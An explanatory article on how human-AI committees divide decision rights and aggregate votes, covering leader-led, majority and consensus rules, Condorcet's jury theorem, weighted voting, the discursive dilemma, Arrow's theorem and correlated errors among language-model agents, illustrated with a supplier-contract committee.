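# Decision rules and the division of authority in organisations with AI agents

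## What does it mean for an AI agent to take part in a decision?

Collective decision-making is the process by which the members of a group, such as a board, jury or purchasing committee, make one choice that holds for all of them. Social choice theory, which studies this process, took its modern form in 1951, when the economist Kenneth Arrow set out formally how individual preferences can and cannot be combined into a joint decision. The members in that theory were people, but organisations now also include AI agents in such groups. An AI agent is software that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal, often with tools such as a web browser or an ordering system. It is built on an AI model, usually a large language model (a program that has learned from text to produce text). A group in which both people and AI agents take part in the decision is a mixed group.

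A company might have two human managers and three AI agents on the committee that approves or rejects supplier contracts. Calling all five "members" leaves unclear what the agents are allowed to do.

### The stages of a decision

Before the company pays a supplier, somebody proposes a contract, others may advise on it, and somebody decides. A member with a veto can block it. Somebody then carries out the decision by signing the contract and placing the order, and somebody may later review the decision and reopen it. A decision right is the recognised power to do one of these things. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) requires any well-governed agent system to separate a model's output from a decision, and a decision from an action. If an agent on the committee writes "approve", that counts only if the committee's rule gives it weight, and even after the committee approves,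 nothing is ordered until someone signs. The same work requires that an agent never have more authority than whoever delegated it, so a manager who may sign contracts up to £50,000 cannot give an agent a limit of £100,000.

Existing systems split these rights in many ways. *Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (2026) describes a system for improving search rankings in which three models from different companies propose or evaluate ideas and vote on which to try next. A human scientist breaks the tie when they disagree on direction. A single agent writes the code and schedules the jobs without needing a vote. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), several agents only advise a representative agent, which reads their answers and settles the conclusion alone. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) studies a manager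 agent with the right of review, which checks other agents' work and can send it back. An agent can also have a veto and no other right. For example, the contract committee could let one agent block any supplier on a sanctions list but give it no say on price or quality.

One reason to keep the rights apart is safety. According to *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (2026), when one agent holds the information, the authority to decide and the power to execute, private data leak more easily, unsafe actions go through, oversight weakens and recovery from failure is poor. Titles are a poor guide to who holds which rights. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) point out in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* that labels such as "assistant", "adviser" or "manager" change how people treat the same technology, and that the status a label lends differs from the authority that an organisation's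 procedures confer. A manager who signs whatever the agents recommend keeps formal authority, the recognised right to decide, but the agents hold real authority, the effective control over what the company decides.

### Three rules, one committee

A decision rule turns the members' views into the group's decision. *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making* (Zhao, Wang and Peng, 2024) defines it as a function. Each of *n* members submits a ballot ranking the alternatives in a set *A*. The ballots together form a profile *P*, and the rule *f* assigns a result *f*(*P*) to every possible profile. For the committee, *n* is five and *A* contains two alternatives, approve and reject. Discussion affects the result by changing the ballots before *f* is applied.

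Under a leader-led rule, one member decides, with or without advice from the others. In the committee, the senior manager would read four recommendations and then sign or refuse, and four votes against her would not bind her. The leader can also be an AI agent. Zhao and colleagues tested a "blind" version, which picks one agent at random and adopts its ranking, and an "informed" version, in which the leader sees everyone's ballots before forming its own view. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024) used a judge. The agents discuss for three rounds and each writes its own solution, then a new agent that took no part in the discussion evaluates them all and writes the final answer. When the leading agent also assigns and checks the work, engineers call it a lead agent or orchestrator. Theorists call a rule anonymous if its result depends on which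 views the members hold and not on who holds them. Leader-led rules lack this property, and among the rules that *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) compares, only the dictatorial ones lack it.

An option wins a majority vote if it gets more than half of the votes. Each of the committee's five members votes to approve or reject, preferably before seeing the other ballots, and three votes decide. The three agents are a majority by themselves, so if they agree, they can approve a contract over the objections of both managers. Under plurality voting, an option needs only more first choices than any other option. With two options and five votes, the two rules give the same result. If the ballot also offers "renegotiate" and "postpone", a contract could pass under plurality with two votes out of five.

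Under a consensus rule, the group discusses a proposal until it reaches a required level of agreement. The contract committee's five members would state their views with reasons, read one another's, and revise their own. The strictest level is unanimity, where a proposal passes only if every member agrees. Each member then has a veto, so one agent can block a contract that both managers want. Since the members may never agree, the committee needs a limit on rounds and a default outcome if they reach that limit. Rejection is the natural default, because the company then goes on as before. Other defaults shift power. In Kaesberg's framework, if repeated votes still produce no winner when the rounds run out, the first agent's solution stands. In the contract committee, this default would let whoever spoke first decide every deadlocked case, so those cases would follow a leader-led rule that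 nobody had chosen.

The committee must also decide what it is voting on. Suppose a contract deserves approval only if the price is fair and the data security is sound. Three of the five members may find the price fair and three may find the security sound, while only two find both. The committee would then approve the contract if it voted on each issue separately, but reject it if it voted on the contract as a whole. The power to choose the procedure is therefore itself a decision right. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) examines this power in AI systems that recommend one option to a group of users, using cases in which two established rules produce different winners from the same ratings. If nobody has specified a rule, a system that returns a single recommendation has also chosen the rule, and being able to run both rules does not give it the authority to choose. The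 same would be true of a committee agent that turned five comments into a "committee view" without instructions on how to count them.

### What "consensus" means

Some organisations use consensus to mean that every member explicitly consents, while others use it to mean that nobody objects, so silence counts as agreement. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, covers both meanings by defining consensus as no one disagreeing or, better, everyone explicitly agreeing. Tillmann adds that it is sometimes unclear whether different papers on AI agents distinguish consensus from majority voting in the same way.

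AI experiments often define consensus by a numerical threshold. Kaesberg's framework offers consensus at 50 per cent, 66 per cent and full agreement, which in the contract committee would mean three, four or five members. The "consensus" of the three models in *Closing the Auto-Research Loop* is a majority vote. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists simple majority voting among its "consensus protocols", along with weighted votes and quorums in which at least *k* of *n* agents must agree. *L-MAD* (2026), a study of AI debate on legal questions, instead distinguishes consensus from voting by procedure. Its consensus agents negotiate one shared conclusion over several rounds, while its voting agents reason separately until a final count. A published result about "consensus" may therefore concern little more than a majority vote after a discussion, and a company has to check the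 threshold before applying the result.

AI agents can fail to answer, so it matters in practice whether a committee counts silence as consent. Zhao and colleagues accepted a set of ballots only if all ten agents returned a complete ranking in the right format. Agents built on the small model Llama 3 8B did so on 1,946 of 5,700 multiple-choice questions, and agents built on GPT-4 did so on 5,572. Newer models probably do better, but a committee that treats silence as consent would still count an agent's crash or garbled reply as a yes.

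### Which rules AI systems have used

Zhao and colleagues also surveyed 52 systems in which several language-model agents work together, and sorted them by how the group decides.

| How the group decides | Systems | What the category contains |
|---|---|---|
| One agent rules | 23 | 22 with an assigned role such as leader, judge or planner; 1 with a small ruling group |
| Plurality voting | 13 | 5 by consensus (defined as unanimous), 4 by relative majority, 3 following the rules of a game, 1 simulating a court |
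| Utilitarian | 1 | The option with the highest payoff wins, on a scale that comes from outside the group |
| No collective decision, or none specified | 15 | 6 social simulations, 4 fixed sequences of tasks, 3 decentralised teams, 2 that leave the decision to people |

Of the 37 systems that had a decision rule, 36 used one-agent rule or some form of plurality voting. Zhao and colleagues count majority voting and unanimous consensus as variations of plurality, so the plurality category includes both systems in which every agent has a veto and systems in which two votes out of five can win. They criticised one-agent rule for depending entirely on a single agent, and plurality voting for ignoring everything on a ballot below the first choice.

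These numbers describe systems from 2023 and 2024, built on models that are now several generations old. Tillmann's review, which covers work up to February 2025, names majority voting, a judge and consensus as the three main methods but does not count how many systems use each. Evidence from 2026 suggests that rule by one agent remains common. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* describes frameworks that place a manager agent above worker agents as increasingly common, but it gives no share to compare with the 23 out of 52.

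### Three yardsticks

A decision is legitimate in the normative sense if the people it affects have good reason to accept it. This can't be measured, so one has to argue from features of the procedure, such as whether a rejected supplier can learn the grounds and contest them. Which features count depends on one's theory of legitimacy. Perceived legitimacy is whether people do accept the decision, which researchers can observe through surveys, experiments and behaviour such as appeals. Yasseri and colleagues report that people accept AI more readily in tasks framed as calculation or prediction than in healthcare, criminal justice or moral judgement.

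Such ratings partly reflect whether the rater won. In an experiment by Cui and Yasseri that the same review describes, teams worked under managers whom the researchers presented as human or AI, and as male, female or of unspecified gender. Evaluations depended on who had received an award, and participants who had received none rated female AI managers particularly badly. A survey of successful suppliers would therefore reveal little about the committee's procedure. Members' views also depend on the decision rule. Kaesberg recounts a 1994 study by Jones of a citizen task force on public housing. In its first year the task force sought consensus, which took a long time and left some members dissatisfied with the outcome. In its second year it required a two-thirds vote. Members then felt that they had more influence, but some disrupted the voting by deliberately staying away. There is nothing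 comparable to record for the AI members because, as Zhao and colleagues note, language-model agents lack the fulfilment that human voters can find in taking part, whatever the result.

Speed covers the time from proposal to decision, the number of rounds of discussion, and the amount of computing used. A decision can do well on one measure and badly on another. The committee's agents might finish three rounds in minutes, after which the contract waits two days for a manager to open it. Zhao and colleagues call the computing used by an election a "voting tax" and find that nearly all of it goes to running the agents rather than counting ballots. A leader-led rule saves computing mainly when the leader does not consult. Their informed leader used more computing than a vote because it needed all the ballots and then one more run of the model. The leader's reading load also grows faster than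 the group. Tillmann cites a derivation by Qian and colleagues in which every agent exchanges messages with every other, a judge reads the whole record, and the amount of text the judge reads grows with the square of the number of agents.

Error correction is the group's ability to stop a member's mistake before it takes effect, or to reverse it afterwards. Researchers usually measure it by comparing the members' first answers with the group's final one on questions with known solutions. They need to count both improvements and new errors, since a group can also abandon a correct answer during discussion. In work by Becker and colleagues that Tillmann summarises, about 0.5 per cent of the discussions improved on the first draft and about 0.8 per cent made it worse. It also helps to separate changes in the members' judgements from the effect of the decision rule, because a majority can overrule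 a mistaken member without changing that member's answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) examines both each model's own judgement after a debate and the group decision, which is made by consensus, a majority vote or a vote weighted by the models' stated confidence.

Another test is to plant errors. Zhao and colleagues replaced members of a ten-agent group, one after another, with agents that voted at random. Most voting rules kept their accuracy until four of the ten were unreliable. Accuracy collapsed first under the informed leader, because nothing could correct the leader once it failed. When Kaesberg had single agents challenge a group's final answer, the agents could detect wrong answers but could not directly improve them. A committee that gives an agent the right of review should therefore decide in advance who will correct the mistakes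 it finds.

All of these tests use questions with known correct answers, and Zhao and colleagues concede that many collective decisions have none. With supplier contracts, a company can check only some of the committee's decisions. It learns that an approved contract was bad when deliveries are late or a dispute arises, and it can count how many such contracts it cancelled in time. It can't count the good contracts the committee rejected, because nobody finds out how those suppliers would have performed. A company that counts only the failures it can see will therefore overrate whichever rule rejects the most contracts.

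## When does a majority vote decide better than a leader?

Some decisions have a correct answer even if nobody knows it at the time. For example, approving a contract is correct if the contract will leave the company better off, whatever the committee thinks. For such decisions, whether to use a vote or a leader depends largely on how often each member is right. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority of moderately reliable people can be far more reliable than any one of them.

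### Condorcet's jury theorem

In Condorcet's jury theorem, an odd number *N* of members vote between two options, one of which is correct. Each member has the same probability *p* of voting correctly, and the votes are independent, so learning that one member was right gives no clue about whether another was. The version in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) also assumes that each option is equally likely to be correct before anyone votes. If *p* is above one half, the majority's accuracy rises towards 1 as the group grows. If *p* is below one half, it falls towards 0, and if *p* is exactly one half, it stays at one half.

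To find the majority's accuracy, one adds up the probabilities of every number of correct votes that is large enough to win:

P(N) = Σ C(N, h) × pʰ × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ʰ, summed from h = (N + 1)/2 to h = N

C(*N*, *h*) is the number of ways to choose which *h* members are right. Suppose each of the contract committee's five members is right 70 per cent of the time. The probability that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309. For exactly four it is 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360, and for all five it is 0.7⁵ = 0.168. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.837.

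| Accuracy of each member | 1 member | 3 members | 5 members | 11 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.352 | 0.317 | 0.247 |
| 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.753 |
| 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.784 | 0.837 | 0.922 |
| 0.8 | 0.800 | 0.896 | 0.942 | 0.988 |

A majority vote among five members who are each right 70 per cent of the time gets about 14 more decisions right in every hundred than a leader who is equally accurate. A leader who is right 85 per cent of the time does slightly better than that vote. But if she takes one of the five seats, the majority's accuracy rises to 87.7 per cent, which is better than she does alone. The company would do better to let her decide alone only if she were right more than about 89 per cent of the time.

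All of this requires a standard of correctness that does not depend on how the group decides. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the real problem in political decisions is often that the question is ambiguous, and a purchasing committee can have the same problem. If a manager votes on whether the supplier is cheap and an agent votes on whether it is safe, both can be right and still disagree. The committee should therefore write down what counts as a good contract before it votes. Independence is harder to ensure, especially among AI agents that share a model and may fail on the same cases.

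### When some members are better than others

Members are rarely equally accurate. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, looked for the best rule for people who share a goal but differ in their ability to identify the right course of action. One of their examples is a firm run by the heads of its production, marketing and personnel departments. If the votes are independent and both options are equally likely to be correct beforehand, the most accurate rule is a weighted majority vote in which each member's weight is proportional to

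log(p / (1 − p))

The fraction *p*/(1 − *p*) is the member's odds of being right. A member at 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1, and one at 0.6 has odds of 1.5 to 1. When independent members agree, their odds multiply, so two members at 0.6 who both vote "approve" give odds of 2.25 to 1 that approval is correct. Votes on the other side divide the odds. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the committee adds up the weights on each side and chooses the side with the larger total. With natural logarithms, a member at 0.6 has a weight of 0.41, one at 0.7 has 0.85, and one at 0.9 has 2.20. The weight is zero at 0.5 and negative below that, because a vote that is usually wrong is evidence for the other option.

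In a five-member committee, suppose one member is right with probability 0.9 and the other four with probability 0.6, all judging independently. A majority vote with equal weights is right with probability 0.786, compared with 0.9 for the expert alone. If votes are instead weighted by each member's log-odds of being right, the four weaker members have a combined weight of 1.62 against the expert's 2.20, so they can't outvote the expert even when they all agree. The optimal weighted vote therefore always follows the expert, as a leader-led rule would. Six members at 0.6 would all have to agree to overrule the expert.

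The best rule can also lie between these extremes. Shapley and Grofman consider a group in which two members are each right with probability 0.9 and three with probability 0.6, which could be the contract committee's two managers and three AI agents. Either manager alone would be right with probability 0.900, an equal vote with probability 0.877, and an optimally weighted vote with probability 0.927. Under the optimal weights, the managers decide if they agree, and a majority of the agents breaks the tie if they don't. The agents improve the result even though each is far less accurate than either manager.

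A member's weight depends only on their own accuracy, but their power over the decision also depends on the other members' accuracy. In another of Shapley and Grofman's examples, three members have accuracies of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, and the best rule lets the strongest decide alone. If the weakest improves to 0.65, the best rule becomes an equal vote, and the strongest member has only one vote in three even though their own accuracy hasn't changed.

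Equal votes are optimal when even the weakest possible majority outweighs the strongest possible minority. In a committee of five, the optimal weights of the three least accurate members must add up to more than those of the two most accurate. *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* also covers an intermediate rule, under which only the most competent members vote, with equal weight. Even when equal votes are not optimal, the loss of accuracy can be small. If one member has an accuracy of 0.85 and the other four have 0.7, equal votes narrowly fail the test, but the optimal weights raise the committee's accuracy only from 0.877 to 0.879.

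*Expert rule versus majority rule under partial information* (1993) finds that, under some assumptions about how expertise varies within a panel, the expert rule is far more likely than majority rule to be optimal, especially in large panels. How often each rule is optimal is different from how much accuracy a group loses by using the one that isn't, so the finding is compatible with Shapley and Grofman's remark that simple majority may be close to optimal in large groups.

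A leader who hears the others' views before deciding can match the weighted vote if she gives each view, including her own, its proper weight. The theoretical case against a leader therefore applies only to leaders who ignore advice or weigh it badly.

### Where the accuracy figures come from

To weight votes, a company has to know how accurate its members are. Shapley and Grofman suggest using each member's track record or, where there is none, having the members rate one another and combining the ratings. Ratings are a weak substitute for a track record on a committee with AI agents, since confident, well-written advice may be rated highly even when it is wrong.

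A company needs long track records to weight votes by accuracy. Suppose an agent was right on 16 of 20 past contracts. A 95 per cent confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 0.58 to 0.92, so its proper weight could be anywhere between 0.3 and 2.4. A member with 20 correct answers out of 20 would get an infinite weight if the company treated that record as the member's true accuracy, and would decide every case alone. A company can test AI agents on a thousand old contracts in a day, as long as the agents can't look up how those contracts turned out, while a manager may need years to build a record of that length. But an agent's record applies only to the version of the software that was tested, so the company has to repeat the test after an update.

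Overall accuracy can also mislead. If nine in ten proposed contracts are good, an agent that approves everything is right 90 per cent of the time. The formula would give it a weight of 2.20, although its vote contains no information. A stricter form of the jury theorem, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, excludes this agent by requiring each member to be right more often than not in each possible situation. For the committee, the two situations are a good contract and a bad one. The company should measure accuracy in each separately, which is hard because, as the previous section explained, it never learns how the suppliers it rejected would have performed.

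The same problem arises when accuracy differs by type of case. Suppose that 80 per cent of the contracts are renewals with known suppliers and 20 per cent are with new ones. Each member is right on 95 per cent of the renewals but only 45 per cent of the new contracts, or 85 per cent overall. If a company put 0.85 into Condorcet's formula, it would expect a majority of five members to be right 97.3 per cent of the time, but the actual figure is 88.0 per cent. The majority is almost always right on renewals, but on new suppliers it is right only 41 per cent of the time, less often than a single member.

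Adding members would not help, because as the committee grew, its accuracy would approach 0.8, which is worse than one member deciding alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, in general, a very large group is right only in cases where its members are more often right than wrong, and in half of the cases where they are right and wrong equally often. The company can give members different weights for each type of contract, or send new suppliers to a manager who knows the market. Either way, it needs a separate record for each type, so each record is shorter and the weights are less certain.

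### Are equal votes fairer?

Another argument for majority voting does not depend on there being a correct answer. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that majority voting is the only rule for choosing between two options that satisfies four conditions, which List and Pettit (2004) set out in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. The rule must produce a result, possibly a tie, for every combination of votes. It must be anonymous, so that it doesn't matter who cast which vote. It must be neutral between the options, so that if everyone switched sides the result would switch too. And it must be positively responsive, so that a winning option can't lose by gaining a vote, and one changed vote is enough to break a tie.

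A rule that requires four approvals out of five violates May's neutrality condition, because it favours rejection. A leader who always takes a side violates only the anonymity condition. Unequal voting weights also violate anonymity, so the jury theorem's weights conflict with May's theorem whenever members differ enough in accuracy. A company then has to decide how much accuracy to give up for anonymity.

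List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, call anonymity compelling because it treats people even-handedly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports deeper reasons, including that citizens have a democratic right to an equal opportunity for influence. Another comes from the philosopher David Estlund, who accepts that some people judge better than others but denies that anyone can identify them beyond reasonable doubt. So, he argues, people excluded under expert rule could rightfully object to being ruled by others.

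Both reasons concern people who have to live under the decisions. An AI agent on a purchasing committee does not live under the contract, and nobody has shown that it has a claim to an equal say. The managers' claim is also weaker than a citizen's, since the company appointed them to the committee. Anonymity protects people from unequal power only because each person can vote just once, but the company can run one copy of an agent or fifty. If every copy had a vote equal to a manager's, whoever configured the software could settle any decision by adding copies.

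When nobody knows who is more accurate, equal votes are a sensible default among members the company has no way to tell apart, such as AI agents with similar records. This default doesn't justify giving an agent the same vote as a manager, because the company can tell the two apart and has different evidence about each. The case for an agent's vote therefore has to rest on the agent's accuracy.

### When the majority contradicts itself

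As the previous section showed, a committee that votes both on each issue and on the contract as a whole can contradict itself by approving every issue but rejecting the contract. Suppose that three members agree that the company should sign if and only if the supplier is solvent and the price is fair. They answer as follows.

| | Is the supplier solvent? | Is the price fair? | Should we sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
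| Manager | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finance agent | Yes | No | No |
| Legal agent | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority is inconsistent even though each member is consistent. It accepts that the supplier is solvent, that the price is fair, and that the company should sign if both are true, yet it votes not to sign. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had first noticed it in courts where several judges decide a case together, and called it the doctrinal paradox. One majority might find that a valid contract existed and another that the defendant broke it, while most of the judges still find the defendant not liable. A company in this position could not give the rejected supplier reasons that supported its decision.

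Majority votes on separate questions can even conflict with a unanimous vote on the decision that depends on them. In List and Pettit's example of a company owned by its employees, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to pay for a safety measure. Two think the danger is serious, two think the measure is effective and two think the loss of pay is bearable. But each worker rejects a different one of these points, so all three vote against the sacrifice. Conflicts can also arise between votes taken months apart. A committee could adopt a rule on supplier debt in January and a price ceiling in June, then find in September that neither fits how most members want to vote on a particular contract.

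Under premise-based voting, the committee votes only on solvency and price and derives the decision from the results. In the table above, it would sign. This keeps the decision consistent with its reasons, but it overrides the two members who oppose signing. In the employees' case, it would override everyone. The committee also has to agree on the premises. If the company added "Is delivery reliable?" as a third premise, a majority voting "no" on it would block a contract that the first two premises supported, so whoever drafts the questions can influence the decision.

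Premise-based voting also changes which mistakes the committee makes. Suppose each of three members is right about solvency 70 per cent of the time and about price equally often, with all errors independent. The jury theorem's formula then gives the probability of a correct decision for each kind of contract.

| The contract is in fact | One member alone | Majority vote on signing | Premise-based voting |
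|---|---|---|---|
| Sound on both counts (sign) | 0.490 | 0.485 | 0.615 |
| Unsound on one count (reject) | 0.790 | 0.886 | 0.831 |
| Unsound on both counts (reject) | 0.910 | 0.977 | 0.953 |

With premise-based voting, the committee approves more of the good contracts but also more of the bad ones. If the four possible combinations of solvency and price are equally common, the two procedures are almost equally accurate overall, at about 0.81. A company that loses more from a bad supplier than from a missed opportunity should vote directly on signing. Premise-based voting is more attractive when different members are good at different questions, because the committee can then weight the finance agent's vote heavily on solvency and the manager's on price. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which procedure is better at finding the truth depends roughly on whether the members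 are competent on the premises or on the conclusion.

Changing how votes are counted cannot fully remove the problem. List and Pettit proved that no procedure can satisfy three conditions and always produce a complete and consistent set of answers that includes everything that follows from them. The procedure must accept any combination of individually consistent views, be anonymous, and treat all questions alike, so that the group's answer to each depends only on the members' answers to that question, in the same way every time. Premise-based voting avoids the problem by dropping the third condition, since it ignores the votes on signing.

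A group can also avoid inconsistent majority decisions if its members can be ordered from strict to lenient so that, on every question, those who say "yes" are all on one side. For example, one member might reject the contract on both counts, a second might accept it only on solvency, and a third might accept it on both. The majority then always agrees with the member in the middle, whose answers are consistent. Discussion may bring a committee closer to this pattern, but it can't guarantee it.

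### Three or more options

A ballot with three options raises a similar difficulty. Suppose one member of a three-person committee prefers "approve", then "renegotiate", then "reject". Another prefers "renegotiate", then "reject", then "approve", and the third prefers "reject", then "approve", then "renegotiate". Two of the three prefer approving to renegotiating, two prefer renegotiating to rejecting, and two prefer rejecting to approving. Whichever option the committee picks, a majority would prefer another one, a result known as Condorcet's paradox.

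Many committees choose among several options by voting on two at a time, with the winner advancing to the next round. With these preferences, the option left out of the first round always wins. If the committee starts with "approve" against "renegotiate", it rejects the contract, and if it starts with "renegotiate" against "reject", it approves it. An agent that only schedules the votes could therefore choose the outcome.

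Arrow's theorem generalises the paradox. Suppose a rule must turn any set of members' rankings of three or more options into a group ranking without cycles. List and Pettit give three further conditions. If every member prefers one option to another, so must the group. The group's ranking of two options must depend only on how members rank those two, which is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. And no member may be a dictator, whose preference the group adopts whatever the others want. Arrow proved that no rule meets all these conditions.

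Independence is the condition that practical voting rules usually violate. Suppose two of the five committee members want to approve a contract, and the other three would all rather renegotiate than approve. If those are the only two options, "renegotiate" wins by three votes to two. If "postpone" and "reject" are also on the ballot and each takes one of those three votes, "approve" wins under plurality with two. The Borda count, which awards points for each place in a member's ranking, also violates independence. In List and Pettit's view, it works well where the group can agree on the relevant options and nobody can manipulate the agenda. A mixed committee therefore has reason to watch which agents may propose options.

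Arrow's theorem does not show that groups of AI agents have no optimal way of deciding, although Tillmann infers this by treating their answers as preferences. The theorem does not apply to a choice between two options, and where an answer is correct or incorrect, a group can reasonably prefer the rule that is right most often. Such a rule exists under the assumptions of Nitzan and Paroush. The choice among voting rules also does not always matter much in practice. When Zhao and colleagues had groups of GPT-4 agents answer multiple-choice questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU, the six ranking-based rules they tried scored between 81.9 and 82.5 per cent, while adopting one random agent's ballot scored 75.6. GPT-4 is an old model, but such a narrow range is to be expected when members share a goal and often agree. Cycles are more of a danger when members want different things, for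 example when one agent is instructed to cut costs and another to avoid risk.

### What a leader avoids, and what it costs

A group that adopts its leader's judgements avoids the discursive dilemma and Condorcet's paradox, as long as the leader's judgements are consistent. List and Pettit see this approach in many companies, where directors have implicit authority to keep the organisation's decisions coherent whatever its members think.

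The benefit depends on the leader being consistent, which the theory assumes. A lead agent that answers "Is the price fair?" in one run and "Should we sign?" in another may contradict itself. It can also recreate the dilemma by compiling a report from the other agents' majority answers, which could be that the supplier is solvent and the price is fair, but that the company should not sign. The company has to make sure that one person or agent judges all the connected questions together.

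When a leader decides alone, the group loses anonymity and whatever the other members know. In the example with two premises, if all four combinations of true and false premises were equally common, a leader as accurate as the other members would be right on about 75 per cent of contracts, compared with 81 per cent for either kind of vote.

A company can reduce this drawback by limiting the leader's power. List and Pettit suggest a leader who decides only when the group's answers conflict, and whose decision the members can appeal against if enough of them object. In the contract committee, everyone would vote on solvency, price and signing, and the senior manager would step in only if the three results contradicted each other. If each of three voters had a 0.7 chance of judging each premise correctly, the manager would step in on about 13 per cent of the sound contracts, 6 per cent of those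 with one flaw and 2 per cent of those with two.

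## What is a vote worth when the AI members make the same mistakes?

The jury theorem multiplies the members' probabilities of being right, which is valid only if their votes are independent. Three AI agents on one committee rarely vote independently. If one misreads a liability clause, the other two are more likely than usual to misread it too. Errors are correlated when members make them on the same cases more often than chance would produce, and such errors reduce the value of each extra vote.

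### Why AI agents err together

The simplest reason AI members make the same mistakes is that they run on the same model. A company can call its three agents "finance", "legal" and "delivery" and give them different instructions, but the same model still makes all three judgements. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, had 28 language models approve or reject items in four tests, such as whether a program works or whether evidence supports a claim. Each model judged every item several times, at a setting that lets its answers vary at random. The median correlation between runs of the same model was 1.00, and a majority of three runs was barely better than one run. Some models' answers vary more between runs than others'. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), which used models to emulate individual voters, Claude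 gave the same vote in all five runs for more than 99 per cent of voters, and Llama did so for 84 to 90 per cent.

Models from different companies also share causes of error. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, point to overlapping training text, similar fine-tuning methods, and distillation, in which developers train one model on the output of another. Agents may also share inputs. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) lists stored search results and earlier responses among the factors that can link a model's outputs. If all three committee agents read the same outdated credit report, they will all overrate the supplier, even if different companies built them.

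Some cases are also harder for everybody, which makes members fail together even if they share nothing else. Kuai and colleagues therefore tested whether pairs of models failed together more often than the difficulty of the questions predicted, judging difficulty by how often the other models failed. They found significant dependence among 18 models from six families. Failing together affects a vote's accuracy in the same way whether the cause is a shared model or a hard contract, but the remedy differs because changing the model won't make a hard contract easier.

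### Three agents or one vote

Suppose again that each of the committee's five members is right 70 per cent of the time. If all five err independently, the majority is right 83.7 per cent of the time. If the three agents always vote alike, they can always outvote the two managers, so the committee is right only 70 per cent of the time, the same as one member. If the company instead gave the model a single vote, the committee would have three independent voters and be right 78.4 per cent of the time.

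Most real agents lie somewhere in between. Suppose that they vote as one in a share *c* of the cases and independently in the rest, while the managers always judge independently. With five votes, the committee's accuracy is then

0.837 × (1 − c) + 0.7 × c

The committee's accuracy drops below 0.784 once *c* exceeds about 0.39, and above that value the committee decides better if it ignores two of its three agents.

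It can do better still by having the agents vote among themselves and cast their majority view as one vote. The pooled vote uses the extra information in the cases where the agents differ, but the agents can no longer outvote both managers. In the same example, a pooled vote beats three separate agent votes once *c* exceeds about 0.17.

### The effective number of voters

Krishna Ladha extended the jury theorem to correlated votes in 1992. *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) summarises his result as showing that the guarantee that a majority outperforms its members weakens as votes become positively correlated. This loss is often expressed as the number of independent voters who would be worth as much as the correlated group.

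Let *r* be the average correlation between two members' mistakes. It is 0 if the mistakes are unrelated and 1 if the members always fail on the same cases. For *n* members with accuracy *p*, *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes as

p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)r)

With independent members, the variance is just *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The correlated group's share of correct votes therefore varies as much as that of a smaller independent group, whose size is the effective number of voters:

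n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

As the group grows, the number of independent members it is worth approaches 1/*r* but never exceeds it, where *r* is the correlation between members' errors. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand members are worth about ten independent ones (*Odds Law*, 2026).

The formula is an approximation because it matches the spread of the votes, not the accuracy of the majority. If the three committee agents always vote alike and the other two members vote independently, the average correlation over all ten pairs of members is 0.3. The effective number of voters is then 2.3, but the majority is right no more often than a single member.

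Two groups with the same effective number can also differ in how often their majorities are right. Suppose each agent in one large group is right on 80 per cent of easy contracts and 60 per cent of hard ones, and half the contracts are hard. Each agent in a second large group is right 73.3 per cent of the time on nine-tenths of the contracts, but only 40 per cent of the time on the remaining tenth. Within each type of contract, the agents' mistakes are independent. In both groups the average accuracy is 70 per cent, the correlation between agents' mistakes is about 0.05, and the effective number approaches 21. As the groups grow, the first group's majority becomes right almost every time, while the second group's majority gets nearly all of the last tenth wrong, because its agents are more often wrong than right on those contracts.

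### How strongly language models' mistakes are correlated

The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, this happened 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Random choice is a low baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

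This measure is also of little use for a vote to approve or reject, because two members who are both wrong about a contract always agree. The vote depends on whether they are wrong about the same contracts. To study this, Li and Hai assumed that each model approves an item when an underlying score passes a cut-off, and estimated how strongly the scores of two models are correlated. For freely downloadable models from different families, the average correlation was about 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. If two members are each right 70 per cent of the time, a correlation of 0.60 between their scores corresponds to a correlation of about 0.39 between their mistakes.

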